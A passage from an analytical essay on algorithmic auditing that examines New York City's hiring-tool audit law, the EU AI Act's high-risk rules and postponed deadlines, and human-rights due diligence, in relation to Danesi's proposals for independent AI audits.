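In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier figure, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants, and in at least one case the auditors had generated the scores at random.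 Employers may also pool their data, so a company can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

Missing data made even the honest figures uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that group could have:

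$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of known applicants in the group, $s$ the number of them selected and $x$ the number of unknown applicants. In the supermarket example, the tool selected 28 of 100 women of group B, which gave an impact ratio of 0.70. If another 20 applicants had left the questions about sex and group blank, and all of them were women of group B, the women's true selection rate could range from 23% if none of the 20 were selected to 40% if all were, and the ratio from 0.58 to 1.00. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption the paper acknowledges is extreme. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

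Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations.

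None of this shows whether hiring in New York became fairer, and it may be impossible to tell from the published audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, so the law did change some behaviour. A legislator who wanted to follow Danesi could fix several faults fairly easily by letting the regulator decide which tools the law covers and requiring employers to file every audit in a public register. The law's limited reach is harder to fix, because most employers rent their tools and the city can place duties on employers but not on software companies based elsewhere. As a result, auditors often can't examine the model or its training data.

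### How far the comparison with accounting holds

Financial auditors follow settled standards, need a licence and can be held liable for bad work. In 2026, only part of this applies to auditors under these two laws.

Auditors have standards for procedure but no agreement on what counts as a pass. Most of the platform auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for examining things other than financial accounts, which covers planning, evidence and reporting. Zornetta notes that the Commission deliberately set no common benchmarks or methods, over the objections of large audit firms, which feared that the results would not be comparable. New York has a common measure, the impact ratio, but sets no threshold for passing.

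Neither the EU law nor New York's requires auditors to hold a licence. The EU law requires proven expertise, and New York's requires an independent auditor with no financial stake in the result. Auditors' liability is unsettled, which seems to have made them timid so far. Albert attributes their silence on matters under investigation partly to fear of legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. Accounting also has regulators that discipline auditors. In November 2025 the British regulator fined BDO, X's new auditor, £6.5 million for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unconnected with X.

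Financial and AI audits also differ in who can act on them, and better standards wouldn't change that. Investors read a company's accounts because they have money at stake, and they can sell their shares if the auditors find something wrong. A rejected applicant has no such power over the supermarket and will probably never see the audit. Danesi's comparison reasonably describes what AI auditing should become, but a legislator who relied on it today would be assuming an established profession when AI auditing is still forming.

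### Audit-washing and the power of large firms

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published by the German Marshall Fund when the AI Act was still a proposal, Goodman and Tréhu warn that a bad audit can be worse than none. They call it "audit-washing" when a company uses an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, to claim that it respects norms it may be breaking. Their main case is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The auditors were independent and their final report, in 2020, was scathing, but the company promised only to adopt more of their proposals and said it would not make every change. That audit concerned the company's policies more than its algorithms. Gerchick and colleagues found a closer example in New York, where an auditor declared tools to have "passed" although it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found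 no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Danesi's programme answers part of this objection, since compulsory audits by independent teams would prevent companies from assessing their own paperwork. She has no answer to the Facebook case, where the auditors did their job and the company chose what to ignore. One answer, suggested by her specialism, is for courts to accept critical audits as evidence. People harmed by a system could then use them to claim damages, which would make ignoring the auditors expensive. The New York experience suggests that companies would respond by hiding critical audits, so auditors would have to send their reports directly to the supervisory agency.

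The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objects that audits divert attention from the power of large technology firms. Even if a hiring tool gave every group the same chance, its supplier could still influence who gets work at hundreds of companies, and an audit that found no bias might make that influence look legitimate.

Danesi shares the concern, and in the Telos essay she calls the concentration of such power in a few companies a democratic challenge of the first order. Her binding rules are meant to counterbalance it. But neither the essay nor the brief proposes using competition law or limiting how widely one supplier's system may spread. The permanent dialogue the brief proposes between the G20 and the companies could even confirm the companies' standing as near-equals of states.

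X exercised this power over the audit itself when it changed auditors. A law could instead require the supervisory agency to choose the auditor and bill the company. That would suit Danesi's demand for independence better than the accounting model she cites, in which companies hire the firms that audit them.

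## How the proposals compare with the EU AI Act and human-rights due diligence

In their T20 Brasil brief, Danesi and Torres Jarrín offer the EU's AI Act as a guideline for other countries. The Act requires much of the transparency that Danesi wants but little of the independent auditing, because it leaves most checks to the company that sells the system. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the duties closest to her proposals.

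### How a system becomes high-risk

According to Danesi and Torres Jarrín, the Act sorts AI systems into four classes of risk. It bans systems with *unacceptable* risk, such as those that score people's social behaviour and lead to unjustified treatment. *High-risk* systems are legal, but their makers and users must meet a long list of requirements. *Limited-risk* systems are mainly chatbots and generators of text, sound or images, and people have a right to know that AI is involved. The Act imposes almost no requirements on the makers of *minimal-risk* systems, such as spam filters.

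The European Commission's *Article 6* describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside check before sale, as some medical devices do. The second applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The supermarket's hiring tool falls under employment.

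A system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares a file for a human assessment. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system, but it does not need an authority's approval beforehand.

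Danesi's harm test could well include AI tools that the EU AI Act leaves out, such as some that a public agency might use when deciding on unemployment benefits. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58* explains, people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authorities. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a system is high-risk if it analyses a claimant's eligibility and recommends an outcome to a case handler. A tool that only summarises medical reports for the case handler may be exempt, although a bad summary can still cause someone to lose a benefit.

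### Bias and the data behind the system

On bias, Danesi and Torres Jarrín cite Article 10. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to act against them. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose and suited to the place where people will use it. These requirements address the training route in Danesi's P.E.A. formula and part of her worry about imported technology. The agency, as the system's deployer (the Act's term for whoever uses a system in their work), has a smaller duty to make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative.

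The Act eases the conflict between bias testing and data protection. Its original text let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the digital omnibus on AI, extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but doesn't require them to look for bias.

One condition of the permission is that no other party may receive or access the sensitive data. Read literally, that would keep an outside audit team from seeing the records it needs, which is awkward for Danesi's proposals. A country that copied this rule but wanted independent audits would have to add an exception for auditors.

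### Who checks the system

Danesi's central demand is for independent audits, and this is where the Act falls furthest short of her proposals. Before a high-risk system is sold or used, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider carries out this assessment alone in seven of Annex III's eight areas, including employment and benefits.

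The exception is biometrics, where the provider needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. A provider that has fully applied official standards may choose to do the check itself instead. AI in regulated products follows the rules for the product, which often involve an outside body.

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) lists the checks a provider makes on its own system. The provider verifies that its quality management complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the system's design, development and planned monitoring match the documentation. These checks happen before launch, so they cannot cover the real impact that Danesi wants auditors to evaluate.

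Self-assessment has advantages. The provider knows the system best, outside assessors are scarce, and an authority can demand the documentation later and impose penalties. The Act also lets the Commission bring notified bodies into the other seven areas without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough assessors exist. Doing so is probably the EU's easiest way to move towards Danesi's position, although a notified body's document review would still cover less than the social and legal audit she describes.

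A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in use, however, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. A hiring tool could therefore learn its recruiters' preferences for years without another assessment, as long as it stayed within the limits the provider had set.

The omnibus does introduce independent auditors in one provision. It allows but doesn't require the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the very large platforms that already undergo yearly audits under the Digital Services Act.

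### The impact assessment and whom it binds

Danesi and Torres Jarrín note that the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but they don't mention what it contains or who has to carry it out. EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended Article 27. Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
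- the groups of people whom this is likely to affect;
- the specific harms that threaten them;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The duty binds public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't apply to critical infrastructure. The benefits agency therefore has to do the assessment, but the supermarket doesn't, even though its hiring tool is also a high-risk system. In the SELA chapter, Danesi goes further than the Act on this point by recommending that companies make ethical impact assessments.

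The agency must send its results on a standard form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The European Commission has invited comments on a draft of the form (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The authority doesn't have to approve the results before the agency starts using the system. In similar cases, the agency may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This saves work but can repeat the provider's oversights.

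Article 27 does not require consultation with the people a system affects. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a guide for EU-funded researchers, includes participation in its method. Danesi's fourth commitment, on diversity, suggests a similar approach. The Act encourages diverse development teams only through voluntary codes of conduct.

### What the public and the claimant learn

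The Act does better on transparency. Providers must register most Annex III systems in a largely public EU database. Public authorities must also register their own use of a system, with a summary of their impact assessment. As EduVerse shows, they may not use a system that its provider has not registered. For public institutions, this is close to the public transparency that Danesi asks for in her Telos essay.

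The EU database is less complete for essential services that private companies provide. A bank that scores borrowers with AI does not have to register as a user, so the public could find the scoring system in the database without learning which banks use it.

The AI Act also requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use such a system to make or support decisions about them. Under Article 86, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rights largely resolve the complaint in the 2024 brief that companies need not disclose their use of AI or how it works. They help a person contest a refusal she has received, but they don't show whether the system is biased against her group.

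Danesi also holds that no important decision should rest on an algorithm alone. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out, which is weaker than a ban on fully automated decisions. The EU's data protection regulation restricts such decisions, but it allows national laws to authorise them if those laws include safeguards.

### The benefits agency under the Act and under Danesi's proposals

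Suppose 10,000 people entitled to unemployment benefit apply to the agency in a year. The supplier trained its system mainly on claims from city offices and states that it wrongly rejects about 3% of valid claims. In this region, 2,000 of the claimants are seasonal farm workers with irregular contribution records. The system wrongly rejects 160 of them (8%) and 160 of the other 8,000 claimants (2%). The overall error rate is 3.2%, close to the supplier's figure.

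Under the Act, the supplier should have noticed that its data didn't suit a farming region, but it also judges its own compliance. The agency carries out its impact assessment and may well list seasonal workers as a group at risk. It registers its use, tells claimants about the system, assigns staff to oversee it and keeps the system's logs for at least six months. It must also monitor the system using the supplier's instructions. If these cover only the overall error rate, the agency will see nothing wrong. If it did find a serious risk, it would have to suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authority.

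A seasonal worker who asks for an explanation might learn that gaps in her contributions counted against her. If enough seasonal workers appeal, someone may notice the pattern. An equality body could also request the documents through the market surveillance authority, which could investigate. The Act gives several parties a chance to discover the problem, but it doesn't require any of them to compare the two groups' results.

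Under Danesi's proposals, an independent team would have to examine the system's real effects. It could do this by deciding 500 valid claims from each group again by hand. The team could expect to find about 40 wrongful rejections among the seasonal workers and 10 among the others. Its lawyers would examine whether the gap amounts to illegal discrimination, and the team would propose corrections.

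The Act also has advantages for the agency's claimants. It clearly assigns duties to the supplier and the agency, and it includes fines and a power to take systems off the market, all matters that Danesi leaves open. Her demand for outsiders would be most persuasive if the agency had built the system itself, because it would then be both provider and deployer and would carry out the conformity assessment of its own software.

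### When the duties apply

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply in August 2026, because technical standards were late and several countries had not set up their authorities in time.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most other parts of the Act, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
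| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as benefits and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't affect the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. The right to an explanation isn't in the postponed chapters either, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which is postponed, so it is unlikely to help a claimant before December 2027.

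The Act gives older systems further relief. If the benefits agency installs its system before December 2027 and doesn't change it significantly, it has until August 2030 to comply. Private deployers have no final deadline. A supplier that sells the first copy of a hiring tool before December 2027 can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design, so the supermarket could buy such a tool in 2029. A country that takes the Act as its guideline would do better to leave out this exemption, because it rewards suppliers for keeping old systems on the market.

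Danesi wrote the brief and the Telos essay before the EU adopted these changes, and she doesn't appear to have reacted to them publicly. In the brief, she and Torres Jarrín praise the Act for being comprehensive and preventive. The delay weakens the claim that it is preventive, at least for systems that agencies and employers introduce in the meantime.

### Human-rights due diligence

The AI Act regulates AI systems, whereas the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, concern all of a company's conduct. The principles cover the state's duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to remedy.

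To meet its responsibility, a company should carry out ongoing due diligence in four steps. It assesses the harm to human rights that it causes, contributes to or is linked to through its business partners. It acts on what it finds, tracks whether its measures work, and communicates the results, especially to the people concerned. If it has caused or contributed to harm, it should help put it right.

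For the supplier of the benefits system, this would include how much the people who label its data earn, which governments it sells to, and what those governments do with the software. An audit of the system would cover only part of the last question. But due diligence can stay very general. A company might report every year that it takes discrimination seriously without publishing any error rates. The two work best together. Due diligence can identify the systems that most need an audit, since the Principles put the most severe harms first, and audits can show whether the company's measures have worked.

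Much of Danesi's argument fits this framework. In her Telos essay, she calls human rights the limit and the horizon for AI and says algorithms affect freedom of expression and association and the right to strike, as well as equality. She also wants new "neurorights" to protect the privacy of people's thoughts. She thinks governments should set clear rules and companies should design products that respect human dignity, which resembles the first two parts of the Guiding Principles. Her work on damages fits the third part, which covers remedy.

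Yet she mentions neither the Principles nor due diligence in the brief or the essay. She calls the companies' part an "ethical obligation", which is surprisingly mild for someone who considers principles without legal force a dead letter. Due diligence would give companies a procedure for meeting that obligation. It would also cover more of her concerns than an audit for bias, which is unlikely to reveal that a company uses its software to obstruct a strike. But due diligence lacks the independence she insists on, since the company examines itself and largely decides what to report.

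The benefits agency's own duties come from the state's human-rights obligations, because it is not a company. *Transparencia Algorítmica* (2025), by the Mexican digital-rights organisation R3D, contrasts a human-rights framework with risk-based approaches and traces states' obligations from a system's conception to its suspension. Starting at conception matters because the agency may have good reasons not to automate the decision at all, and a conformity assessment takes the system's purpose as given.

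Two existing methods apply a rights-based approach to individual systems. UNESCO's ethical impact assessment, which Danesi recommends in the SELA chapter, is mainly for public bodies that buy AI. They first examine the project's purpose and whether AI is the right means, then assess the harm the system might do under each of UNESCO's ethical principles. Users of HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2024, analyse the context, involve the people affected, rate how serious, widespread, likely and reversible the possible harm is, and plan how to reduce or remedy it. Both methods would probably have drawn the agency's attention to seasonal workers, but they are voluntary and don't require an independent auditor.

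### Laws that could require more

The EU made due diligence compulsory for large companies in a 2024 directive, then narrowed the directive before it applied. In December 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, apply it from July 2029, and drop the EU-wide rules on civil liability. Few specialist AI suppliers are that large. The directive also mainly covers a company's own operations and supply chain and hardly covers what customers do with its products, so even a very large supplier would not have to investigate how the agency treats seasonal workers. Danesi specialises in damages, so the loss of the liability rules may disappoint her most.

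Brazil's AI bill (No. 2338 of 2023) would require algorithmic impact assessments for high-risk systems. The Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would bind private developers and users as well as public bodies, so unlike Article 27 it could apply to the supermarket. They would have to keep the assessment up to date throughout the system's life and publish its conclusions, apart from trade secrets. The original bill was even closer to Danesi's proposals, because it required functionally independent professionals with technical, scientific and legal knowledge to carry out the assessment and let the authority decide when they had to come from outside the company.
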